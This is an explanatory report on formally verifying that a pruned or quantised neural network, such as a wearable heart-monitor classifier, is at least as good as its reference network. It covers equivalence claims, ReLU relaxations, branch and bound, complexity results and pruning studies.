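# Proving that one neural network is at least as good as another, and whether such proofs scale to convolutional networks

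## What it means to compare two networks by proof

Neural network verification is the field of proving statements about a network's output for every input in some set, not only for tested inputs. Most of this work deals with one network at a time. A smaller line of work proves how the outputs of two networks built for the same task relate, for example that they agree, or that one is right wherever the other is. Engineers mostly need such proofs when they shrink a trusted network to fit a small device and want to know what was lost. The trusted network is called the reference network, and the one compared with it is called the candidate network.

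*Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2025) compares networks for heart monitoring, using recordings of 14 cardiac patients from a public database of electrocardiograms (ECGs). Each patient had a personal network that sorted heartbeats by type, with an average accuracy of 92.2%. The researchers made a pruned copy of each network by setting to zero every weight smaller than a tenth of the largest one, and the copies averaged 90.7%. A wearable monitor has room for the copy but not the original, so we want to know whether the copy is right whenever the original is.

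The two percentages are not enough to determine that. Suppose one patient's networks match these averages on 1,000 test beats, with the original right on 922 and the copy on 907. The copy may have misclassified 15 beats that the original got right and corrected none of the original's errors, or it may have misclassified 93 and corrected 78. The accuracies are the same in both cases. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy barely changed in compressed language models even though some answers flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The number of flips depends on how many decisions were close to begin with, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026).

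### Why people shrink networks, and what they check afterwards

Three methods of shrinking a network are common in wearable devices. Pruning removes weights, usually the smallest, by setting them to zero. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the large one. Quantisation halved the memory of one ventricular fibrillation detector from 40 to 20 kilobytes, cut its computing time from about 4.8 seconds to 0.6, and reduced its energy use nearly eightfold, according to *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of machine learning on wearables.

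The usual check on a quantised network is statistical. *Real-Time Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification Using TinyML on Ultra-Low-Cost Microcontrollers* reports a heartbeat classifier that became 75% smaller under 8-bit quantisation. Its outputs on validation data before and after quantisation correlated almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), which the paper offers as evidence that the decision boundaries were preserved. The correlation is decent evidence about typical beats but weak evidence about beats close to a boundary, where a tiny shift in the score can change the answer while barely affecting the correlation. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), a defibrillator study, reports a mild version of this problem. Quantisation had minimal impact on performance, but the slack at the chosen decision threshold shrank from 0.21 to 0.15 percentage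 points, and the paper recommends refitting the threshold after quantisation.

More testing reduces doubt but can't remove it, because each test runs only one input. An adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to an input that makes the network fail, also runs one input at a time. When an attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. Testing every input near a single recorded heartbeat is impossible. The heartbeat networks take 320 numbers as input, and even if each could move only to one slightly higher or one slightly lower value, there would be 2³²⁰ combinations, a number with 97 digits. A proof covers the whole set at once. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), a verifier can finish, unlike testing, because it works on finitely many sub-problems that together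 cover every input.

### Networks, margins and regions

A proof needs an exact claim, but we can rarely state exactly everything a single network should do. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it takes to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks for such tasks. A trusted network can partly serve as the missing specification. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) include equivalence to a reference network among the properties that are comparatively easy to state formally.

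The networks compared are mostly feed-forward ReLU classifiers, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and applies a nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit. This function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The final layer, which commonly omits the ReLU, produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

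Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so a proof about correctness can leave it out. The proof can use the margin instead, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class. If a normal beat gets a logit of 2.0 for "normal" and 1.3 for "abnormal", the margin is 0.7 and the ratio of the two probabilities is e^0.7, or about 2. The decision is correct when every margin is positive. Baninajjar and colleagues start from the ratio of probabilities and take its logarithm, which gives the same margin.

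The input region is usually a box around one sample. Given a sample s and a distance δ, the δ-neighbourhood of s contains every input x with |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ δ for each coordinate i, so all coordinates can vary at once and independently. Albarghouthi explains that requiring a claim to hold for every possible input would be too strict, because most combinations of pixel values are meaningless noise and it does not matter how two networks classify them.

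Proofs over a box assume that the label of s is correct for every input in the box. Solvers don't check this assumption, and a cardiologist labelled only s, the beat at the centre. The assumption is reasonable for small δ. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a handwritten 7 is still a 7 after each pixel changes by up to 0.2. With δ = 1, however, the box contains an entirely black image and an entirely white one, so a proof over it would be mathematically sound but would treat both images as 7s. Choosing δ for an ECG is therefore partly a medical judgement.

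With these definitions the question about the wearable becomes precise. For every x in the box, if all margins of the reference network are positive, are all margins of the candidate positive too? (Other claims are possible, such as nearly equal outputs or agreement on the top class.)

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim or refute it with a counterexample, which is a specific input where the claim fails. It may also run out of time before doing either. The rules of the field's annual competition, set out in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), give 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, 0 for no answer, and −150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the tool reporting a counterexample has the burden of proof, since anyone can check a counterexample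 by running the network on it.

The heavy penalty protects soundness, which means that a verifier never proves a false claim. A verifier that is also complete settles every claim, true or false, given enough time. That can take very long. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. Even a sound verifier's proof may not hold on a real device, because most verifiers assume exact real numbers, whereas devices round. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified over the real numbers were not robust at the level of bits.

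### Bounding a single neuron

Nearly all the difficulty comes from ReLU, because everything else in a layer is linear. A verifier first computes the range of each ReLU's input. The simplest way is to propagate intervals through the network. In an example of Albarghouthi's, a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 2 and 3, so the ReLU's input is between 2 and 5. That ReLU is always active and copies its input. If the range were −5 to −2, the output would always be 0. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so it adds no difficulty.

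Now take a neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, with output y = max(0, z). It is an unstable neuron: within the region its input can have either sign. The crudest description of it is an interval, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. This is true but forgets which output belongs to which input, and so it admits impossible pairs such as z = −1 with y = 1. The triangle relaxation keeps some of the connection, with three inequalities:

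- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ (z + 1)/2

On a plot of y against z, these enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its area is ½, compared with 2 for the box that the interval allows. For a general input range from l to u, the third inequality becomes y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). No smaller convex shape contains the whole ReLU curve, but the triangle still includes points that are not on the curve, such as z = 0 with y = ½. Many fast verifiers use a looser shape, replacing the two lower edges with a single line y ≥ αz. They tune the slope α between 0 and 1, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

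False points start to matter when neurons combine, and comparing two networks combines them from the start. If the reference network contains this neuron, the candidate contains an identical one with output y′, and both receive the same z, then y′ always equals y. Interval bounds still allow y′ to fall below y by as much as 1, because they permit y = 1 and y′ = 0. The triangles allow a shortfall of up to ½, because y = ½ and y′ = 0 satisfy every inequality at z = 0.

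Finding that worst case means solving a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Here the minimum of y′ − y over z, y and y′ is −½. A minimum of 0 would have proved that the candidate never falls short, because the triangles contain all the true behaviour, but −½ neither proves nor disproves it. The apparent counterexample at z = 0 is not real, because both real neurons output 0 there.

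Splitting the neuron at z = 0 completes the proof. Both neurons output 0 where z ≤ 0 and z where z ≥ 0, so both are linear in each half and their difference is exactly 0.

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it builds the split into its constraints. For the neuron above, we add a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and require y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. With a = 1 the inequalities force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0, so the description is exact. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two inequalities gives 2y ≤ z + 1, the upper edge of the triangle again. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that some solvers relax undecided neurons in this way. In the exact description, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so thirty of them have more than a billion combinations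 of signs.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tries to visit as few of those combinations as it can. It first bounds the whole problem with a relaxation and stops if the bound proves the claim. Otherwise, it runs the network on the relaxation's worst point and stops if that point is a real counterexample. If it isn't, the method picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem in two by the sign of that neuron's input, and treats each half the same way.

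Zhang and colleagues trace this on a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, where the claim is that the output plus 2.5 never drops below zero. The first relaxation gives a lower bound of −2.1, which is a false alarm. Splitting one neuron produces two sub-problems, which also give false alarms, and splitting those produces four. Two of the four have a lower bound of 0.4, which proves the claim there. The third has a bound of −0.3, another false alarm. The fourth has a bound of −1.4, and its worst point is a real counterexample, so the search stops. If there were no counterexample, splitting would have continued until every piece was proved, at the latest when no unstable neurons remained and each piece was linear. This is why the method is both sound and complete. It can also split the input box instead of the neurons, which suits networks with few inputs.

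Leading tools combine these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, uses fast linear bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, and turns to mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. Such tools, and the format for stating problems to them, were originally developed for single networks. To compare two networks, researchers could merge them into one larger network with a shared input. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a revised format that lets one query declare several networks. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in this format, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

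### Convolutional layers

The heartbeat networks are convolutional, as are many networks for images and signals. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every value from the layer before, each through its own weight. A convolutional layer instead applies a small filter, which is a short list of weights, at every position of the input. With four inputs and a filter of size two, the same two weights act on (x₁, x₂), then on (x₂, x₃), then on (x₃, x₄). On an image, the filter is a small grid of weights that moves across the picture, so it responds to the same pattern wherever it appears.

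Convolution is still linear and can be written as a matrix multiplication, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes. Margins, boxes, triangles and splits therefore apply unchanged. But a convolutional layer has fewer weights per neuron, because it reuses the same filter at every position. A filter of 64 weights that moves one step at a time along 320 values stops at 257 positions, and each position is a neuron with its own ReLU. A convolutional network can therefore take up little memory and still have many neurons for a verifier to handle, any of which may be unstable.

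## Choosing the claim to prove

Researchers try to prove five different claims about a pair of networks. One is that a pruned heartbeat network is right wherever the original is right. The claims differ in which changes they allow. A good candidate fails if the claim is too strict, and a bad one can pass if it is too loose.

Let fₖ(x) be the reference network's logit for class k on input x, and f′ₖ(x) the candidate's. When we know the correct class, let Mⱼ(x) be the correct class's margin over another class j in the reference network, and M′ⱼ(x) the same margin in the candidate. The confidence threshold τ is between ½ and 1. Each condition in the table must hold for every x in the input region.

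| Claim | Condition | Symmetric? | Needs the correct label? | Suits someone who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | fₖ(x) and f′ₖ(x) differ by less than ε for every class k | Yes | No | uses the output values themselves, as in regression or control |
| Top-1 equivalence | The same class has the highest logit in both networks | Yes | No | acts only on the chosen class and wants an exact replacement |
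| Confidence-based equivalence | The same class has the highest logit in both networks wherever the reference network's confidence is at least τ | No | No | trusts the reference network when it is confident and wants a guarantee over a wide region |
| Directional implication | If Mⱼ(x) > 0 for every j, then M′ⱼ(x) > 0 for every j | No | Yes | is replacing a trusted classifier and accepts corrections but no new errors |
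| Margin preservation | M′ⱼ(x) ≥ Mⱼ(x) for every j | No | Yes | also wants the candidate to stay as far from a wrong decision as the reference network |

### Who each claim suits

In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues consider ε-equivalence most suitable for regression, where the output is a quantity, and Top-1 equivalence most suitable for classification. The right ε depends on the scale of the outputs. They used 0.05 for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions and 15 for a network that reads handwritten digits, so anyone choosing ε has to know what size of change matters in the application. Equivalence takes longer to prove when ε is smaller. On the collision networks, one of the methods they tested reached the three-hour time limit on three of four pairs when ε was 0.05 or less.

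Top-1 equivalence ignores the size of the outputs, but it counts every change of class as a failure, even one that corrects a mistake. In the earlier example of a pruned heartbeat network with 93 new errors and 78 corrections, all 171 beats would violate Top-1 equivalence, but only the 93 new errors would violate directional implication. Baninajjar and colleagues therefore prefer a one-way claim for comparing a medical network with its compact copy.

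Top-1 equivalence is also usually false over a large region, because pruning a network always changes some of its decisions. For this reason, Teuber and colleagues proposed confidence-based equivalence in 2024. They call it δ-Top-1 equivalence, where δ is the threshold, but this report uses δ for the size of the input region. They tested it on small networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Their input regions were boxes measured in standard deviations of the whole data set, not neighbourhoods of single samples.

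Such wide boxes contain inputs from several classes. This does not affect claims that need no label, but it rules out directional implication and margin preservation.

Two of the claims can be vacuously true. Directional implication holds whatever the candidate does if the reference network is wrong everywhere in the region, and so does confidence-based equivalence if the reference network never reaches confidence τ there. Baninajjar and colleagues use only correctly classified samples, which avoids the first problem at least at the centre of the region. Finding one input in the region on which the reference network's confidence exceeds τ rules out the second, though a claim that covers very few inputs is still of little use.

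### Which claims imply which

Leaving ties aside, these implications always hold:

- Top-1 equivalence implies directional implication in both directions. If the networks choose the same class and one is right, so is the other.
- Top-1 equivalence implies confidence-based equivalence at every threshold, and confidence-based equivalence at one threshold implies it at any higher one, because a higher threshold covers fewer inputs.
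- Margin preservation implies directional implication. If the reference network's margins are all positive and the candidate's are at least as large, the candidate's are positive too.

Ties matter because the 2024 paper's formal definition of Top-1 equivalence requires every class that ties for first in the reference network to be first, or tied for first, in the candidate. Reference logits of (2, 1) and candidate logits of (1, 1) meet this condition, but they fail it if the networks swap roles.

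ε-equivalence is missing from the list. Suppose the reference network outputs (0.51, 0.49) and the candidate outputs (0.49, 0.51). Each output differs by 0.02, so the networks are ε-equivalent on this input with ε = 0.03, yet they choose different classes. If the first class is correct, directional implication fails as well. Making ε smaller doesn't solve the problem, since some input may lie even closer to the boundary.

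Agreement on the class does not imply ε-equivalence either. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every decision the same, but it turns (0.51, 0.49) into (51, 49), moving the first logit by more than 50. In practice, Teuber and colleagues found input regions around handwritten digits where a pruned network passed one of the two tests and failed the other.

Halving all logits also keeps every decision, but it breaks margin preservation. If the first class is correct, logits of (2, 1) give a margin of 1, and the halved logits (1, 0.5) give only 0.5. If the second class is correct, both networks are wrong. Halving then raises the margin from −1 to −0.5, which margin preservation allows, but doubling lowers it to −2, which margin preservation forbids. Unlike directional implication, margin preservation therefore restricts the candidate even where the reference network is already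 wrong.

If margin preservation holds in both directions, the two networks have identical margins throughout the region, which is unlikely for networks that really differ. Directional implication in both directions is a much weaker claim. With two classes, it amounts to Top-1 equivalence. With three, the networks can still disagree. If the correct class is A, the reference network may choose B and the candidate C, and both implications hold on that input because neither network is right.

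An experiment by Baninajjar and colleagues illustrates how much stronger margin preservation is than directional implication. They compared an ordinary network with two trained to resist adversarial attacks, one against weaker attacks and one against stronger ones. With δ = 0.001, verifying each network separately showed that all three were correct throughout the neighbourhood of every sample, so directional implication holds between any two of them, in both directions, on all the samples. But the researchers could prove on only 42% of samples that the network trained against stronger attacks had margins at least as large as those of the network trained against weaker attacks, and the reverse on only 20%.

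On the remaining 38% or so they proved neither. Either the network with the larger margin changes within the neighbourhood, or the relaxation was too loose to prove that it doesn't. The paper reports these percentages as "established implication", but they tested margin preservation, so a low percentage isn't evidence that a network makes new errors. The researchers note that their method can test directional implication on its own, by looking for the candidate's smallest margin where the reference network's margin is positive.

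Engineers often shrink a network in stages, for example by pruning it and then quantising the result, so it matters whether proofs about each stage combine into a proof about the whole. Baninajjar and colleagues prove that they do for margin preservation, because the relative margins of the two stages add up, and the sum of two non-negative margins is also non-negative. Proofs of directional implication and Top-1 equivalence combine as well. With ε-equivalence the errors add, so two stages with ε = 0.03 guarantee only ε = 0.06 overall.

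Confidence-based equivalence doesn't combine at all. Suppose the confidence threshold τ is 0.9, and on some input the original network outputs class A with confidence 0.95, the pruned one outputs A with confidence 0.6, and the quantised one outputs B. The original and pruned networks pass the comparison because they output the same class. The pruned and quantised networks also pass, because the pruned network's confidence is below τ, which exempts the input. But the original and quantised networks output different classes, and the original's confidence is above τ, so the quantised network has to be compared with the original directly.

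### From confidence to closeness

ε-equivalence can't guarantee a decision near a boundary, but it can once we know how far the reference network is from the boundary. Its confidence tells us. Suppose the reference network gives class i a probability of at least τ:

e^(fᵢ) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(fₙ)) ≥ τ

Multiplying by the denominator and moving every term with fᵢ to the left gives

(1 − τ) · e^(fᵢ) ≥ τ · (the sum of e^(fⱼ) over all other classes j).

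Exponentials are positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For each other class j, then, (1 − τ) · e^(fᵢ) ≥ τ · e^(fⱼ), and taking logarithms yields

fᵢ − fⱼ ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

With τ = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.197. If one class has at least 90% of the probability, no other class can have more than 10%, so the ratio of their probabilities is at least nine to one.

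In the worst case, the candidate's logit for the winning class is lower than the reference network's and its logit for a rival is higher, so both changes narrow the gap. The winning class stays the same if each logit moves by less than half the gap, which is about 1.098 for τ = 0.9. For example, logits of (2.2, 0) give the first class a confidence of just over 0.9. If both move by 1.0 in the worst directions, they become (1.2, 1.0) and the first class still wins, but if both move by 1.2, they become (1.0, 1.2) and the second class wins. In general, ε-equivalence of the logits implies confidence-based equivalence whenever ε is at most half of ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

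| Threshold τ | Guaranteed gap | Change each logit can withstand (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.098 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.297 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.118 | 8.059 |

A high threshold makes the claim easier to prove but less useful, because it covers only the inputs on which the reference network is nearly certain. For three of the particle-jet networks, Teuber and colleagues could prove equivalence only at the highest threshold in the table, and they call that guarantee extremely limited. At a threshold of 0.5, the reference network's top two logits can be arbitrarily close, so showing that the two networks' logits are close isn't enough to prove that they make the same decision.

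The confidence implies the gap, but the converse fails with more than two classes. If there are ten classes and the winner leads each of the other nine by exactly ln 9, it is nine times as probable as each of them. Together the nine are as probable as the winner, so its confidence is only 0.5. With five classes and the same lead, its confidence would be 9/13, or about 0.69.

Teuber and colleagues use the gap condition in place of softmax because it is linear, which suits the linear programs behind their proofs. The condition is looser than the softmax one, so their verifier also checks some inputs that the claim doesn't cover. Any proof it finds is still valid, because the extra inputs only make the claim harder to prove. But a counterexample may be an input on which the reference network's confidence is below τ. In 1,600 queries about the jet networks, which have five classes, this happened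 with the first counterexample 62 times. Further search found a real one in 52 of those cases. With two classes the condition is exact, so this doesn't happen.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Logits of (0.51, 0.49) give the first class a confidence of 0.505. Multiplying both logits by 100 raises that confidence to 0.88 without changing the predicted class. The claim therefore covers more inputs when the reference network is overconfident, and can cover almost none when it is underconfident. Researchers can reduce this problem by calibrating the network, which means training it so that its confidence matches how often it is right.

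### How hard the claims are to decide

Changing the claim does not avoid the worst-case difficulty of verification. Like Top-1 equivalence, ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete to decide. Teuber and colleagues proved the ε-equivalence result in 2021 for all the usual p-norms used to measure the distance between outputs.

These results rest on the difficulty of finding a violation. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly given the right hint. Here the hint is a list of which ReLUs are active at the violating input. Once we fix that list, both networks are linear, and a linear program can find the violation in time polynomial in the networks' size. Finding a violation is therefore in NP, and the 2021 and 2024 papers show that it is as hard as any problem in NP. Proving equivalence means showing that no violation exists, which is the coNP-complete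 problem.

The hardness proof for Top-1 equivalence turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a pair of networks. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. A ReLU network N can evaluate the clauses if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not q" becomes 1 − q, and "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). Adding up the results counts the satisfied clauses. With some further conditions that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input x meets a list of strict linear inequalities on x and N(x). The pair of networks is built as follows:

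1. The reference network takes the first output of N and returns two logits, that output plus 1 and that output minus 1. It always chooses class 1.
2. The candidate computes, for each inequality, the left side minus the right side, which is negative exactly when x meets the inequality. It then finds the largest of these values, d, by repeatedly using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).
3. The candidate returns the logits d and −d. It chooses class 2 exactly when d is negative, which means that x meets every inequality.

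So the two networks disagree exactly at the solutions of the puzzle. For example, replace the puzzle with the condition 0.4 < x < 0.6. Then d is the larger of x − 0.6 and 0.4 − x. At x = 0.5, d is −0.1 and the candidate chooses class 2, unlike the reference network. At x = 0.7, d is 0.1 and both choose class 1. A fast method for deciding Top-1 equivalence would therefore give a fast method for 3SAT, and no such method is known.

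For confidence-based equivalence, Teuber and colleagues set the gap between the reference network's two logits to ln(τ / (1 − τ)). Its confidence is then exactly τ on every input, so the threshold excludes no inputs and the rest of the argument still holds. The problem is therefore coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the others. But a linear program can't express softmax, so the argument about checking a hint no longer works, and the proof doesn't establish coNP-completeness.

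The one-way claims are no easier to prove. If we declare class 1 correct in the construction above, the reference network is always right, and directional implication fails exactly at the solutions of the puzzle. Margin preservation includes single-network verification as a special case. If the reference network gives every class the same logit, its margins are zero, so the claim is just that the candidate's margins are never negative.

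Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) examine the worst case in more detail in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and the simplest complete method checks them one by one. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time, they prove that no method can do substantially better on every network. Both the number of inputs and the depth appear in the exponent, and keeping just one of them small doesn't remove the difficulty.

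Worst-case results predict that any complete verifier will run out of time on some pairs of networks, but they are poor predictors of how it will do on a particular pair. The collision-avoidance networks in the 2024 experiments have five inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives 50²⁵, about 3 × 10⁴². With a limit of two minutes per query, Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, still settled 303 of 306 ε-equivalence queries about these networks, proving 150 and refuting 153. The hardness proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, whereas a trained network may have few unstable neurons on a small region, and a loose bound may be enough to prove the claim.

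Network size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses image classifiers with up to 19 convolutional layers. The team that proposed it removed the images on which a fast linear bound proved the claim without any branching, because they would have been too easy. Another benchmark uses a single network with 138 million parameters, but its regions range from changes to one pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values, and the number of inputs that vary is what counts in the exponent.

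The choice of algorithm also matters within the same complexity class. On nine pairs of networks, Teuber and colleagues' 2021 method took 54,390 seconds in its first version and 1,553 after they improved it, a 35-fold speedup with no change in worst-case complexity. Tracking the difference between two networks layer by layer greatly helps with ε-equivalence but not with Top-1 equivalence, even though the two claims are equally hard in the worst case.

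## Verifying each network separately and comparing the scores

The simplest way to compare two networks by proof needs only a verifier for single networks. We choose some test samples and a δ, run the verifier on both networks around every sample, and count the regions in which it proves each network correct. A network's certified accuracy is its count divided by the number of samples. For example, if the samples are 100 heartbeats and the verifier proves the reference network correct in 54 regions and the candidate in 60, their certified accuracies are 54% and 60%.

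We can also compare the two networks' average radii, where a sample's radius is the largest δ at which the proof still succeeds. A radius is more informative than a yes or no answer at a single δ, but finding it takes several runs of the verifier.

Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, counted proved regions to find out how pruning affects robustness. They used ResNet4, a small convolutional network with shortcuts that carry values past some layers, to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set and to detect frost in NASA's images of the surface of Mars. For each task they trained ten networks from different random seeds. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the weights in the convolutional layers, smallest first, and retrained each pruned network until it reached the accuracy required of the originals (99.4% on digits, 84% on Mars),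 which gave 90 networks per task. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

The table gives the average number of regions proved out of 100, with the standard deviation across the ten networks.

| Convolutional weights removed | Digits, δ = 0.007 | Mars, δ = 0.0003 | Mars, δ = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
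| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning ratio is 40–50% for digits and 70–80% for Mars. Heavy pruning clearly harms the digit networks, but the gains are doubtful. If we treat the groups as independent, the gain of 5.4 regions at 40% pruning on digits has a standard error of about 12.5. The gain of 4.8 regions on Mars is more convincing, with a standard error of about 2, but it comes from the best of eight pruning ratios and disappears at the largest δ. Changing the random seed alters the score far more than moderate pruning does. Comparing each pruned network with the one of the ten originals it was made from might have measured the effect of pruning more precisely, but the paper reports only group averages.

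### Totals hide which regions changed

In the heartbeat example, the reference network had 54 proved regions and the candidate had 60. These totals don't show whether the candidate kept all 54 and added six, or lost 40 of them and added 46 others. Test accuracy has the same problem, but with single inputs instead of regions.

The remedy is to keep the result for each region. That can settle directional implication in some of them:

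- If the verifier proves the candidate correct throughout a region, the implication holds there, whatever the reference network does.
- If the verifier finds an input on which the candidate is wrong, we can run the reference network on that input. If the reference network is right, the implication is false.
- In all other cases the question stays open. Both networks may be wrong somewhere in the region while the candidate is still right wherever the reference network is, and combining two separate sets of bounds is usually too imprecise to prove that.

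Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) kept results for each input in an early study, *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to know whether a proof about a network still holds after quantisation when nobody can rerun the verifier, for example because the device quantises the network itself. They took two fully connected networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), and made 8-bit copies without retraining. Their verifier, DLV, changes pixels in fixed steps up to a chosen total and checks all the resulting images. When the original network classified all of them correctly, they ran the same images through the copy.

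The copy also classified all of these images correctly for 98.63% to 99.69% of the samples, depending on the data set and the settings. In one setting, the original was robust around 2,323 digits and the copy passed on 2,312 of them. But Duncan and colleagues tested the copy rather than verifying it. DLV chose the images to cover the region for the original network, and they aren't guaranteed to cover it for the copy. Whenever the copy failed, it misclassified just one of the images generated around that sample. A finite set of images can easily miss failures that rare, so the percentages are better read as upper limits on how often the copy kept the original's robustness.

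### More robust, or only easier to analyse

A proof can fail because the network is wrong somewhere in the region or because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Pruning affects both. For example, a network with the two identical neurons from the earlier triangle relaxation example could have a margin of 0.1 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z). The margin is 0.1 everywhere, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.1 − ½ = −0.4, so the proof fails. If we prune the connections from both neurons to the output, the network computes the same function but the proof succeeds, so certified accuracy rises even though robustness hasn't changed.

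Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* why this also happens in less artificial networks. If each input xᵢ of a neuron can move by up to rᵢ in either direction, interval bounds allow the weighted sum to move by up to |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … in either direction. Setting a weight to zero removes its term. The ranges become narrower, so fewer include zero and fewer neurons are unstable. In their experiments, the share of unstable neurons generally fell as they pruned more.

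The researchers tested a seven-layer convolutional network, the largest they could verify completely on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 2/255 and adversarial training, the unpruned network had an accuracy of 82.4%, or 68.6% under attack. Its certified accuracy, the share of regions the verifier could prove, was only 1.5%. After the researchers removed 97% of the convolutional weights and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, or 55.4% under attack, but its certified accuracy rose to 23.5%.

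The verifier could spend up to 300 seconds on each image. It averaged 279 seconds on the unpruned network, so it must have run out of time on most images. On the pruned network it averaged 135 seconds.

Together, a proof score and an attack score bracket the true value. The share of regions in which a network is really robust is at least the share proved and at most the share that survives attack. For the unpruned network that means somewhere between 1.5% and 68.6%, and for the pruned one between 23.5% and 55.4%. The ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust. (Even these ranges are approximate. Li and colleagues verified 200 images, and 55.4% of 200 is not a whole number, so the attack score must come from a different set.)

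The evidence is better for networks that went through certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds as part of the training objective. For these networks, pruning raised ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0% and certified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1%. A network can't be robustly correct more often than it is correct, so its robust accuracy lies between its certified and ordinary accuracy. That range was 43.0–54.1% before pruning and 50.1–61.0% after. The two ranges still overlap, but much less.

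### Networks built to be easy to verify

Some researchers change networks to make proofs easier. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen et al., 2022) replaced some neurons with linear functions and raised certified robustness on CIFAR-10 by over 30% without certified training. *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) starts from a trained network and makes it sparse one layer at a time. For each layer, it solves a linear program that minimizes the sum of the absolute weights. The constraints preserve the network's decision on every validation sample, as well as whether each neuron is active or inactive on that sample. Another constraint limits how much each neuron's value can change. In the strictest setting the values can't change at all, so the sparse network gives the same outputs as the original on the validation samples.

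The measured benefit depends heavily on the verifier. For a digit network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons and δ = 0.01, the fast verifier ERAN proved 27% of regions robust for the original and 84% for the sparse version. SafeDeep, a slower and more precise verifier, proved 76% and 90% for the same two networks. The gap shrank from 57 points to 14 because ERAN had missed at least 49 points of the original's robustness. But a more precise verifier doesn't always narrow the gap. With δ = 0.02, ERAN proved 0.5% for the original and 29.5% for the sparse version, while SafeDeep proved 7% and 73%, so the gap grew from 29 points to 66.

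Ratios can be even more misleading. The paper's introduction reports up to 76 times more verified samples, but this compares 76 of 200 test images (38%) with one (0.5%).

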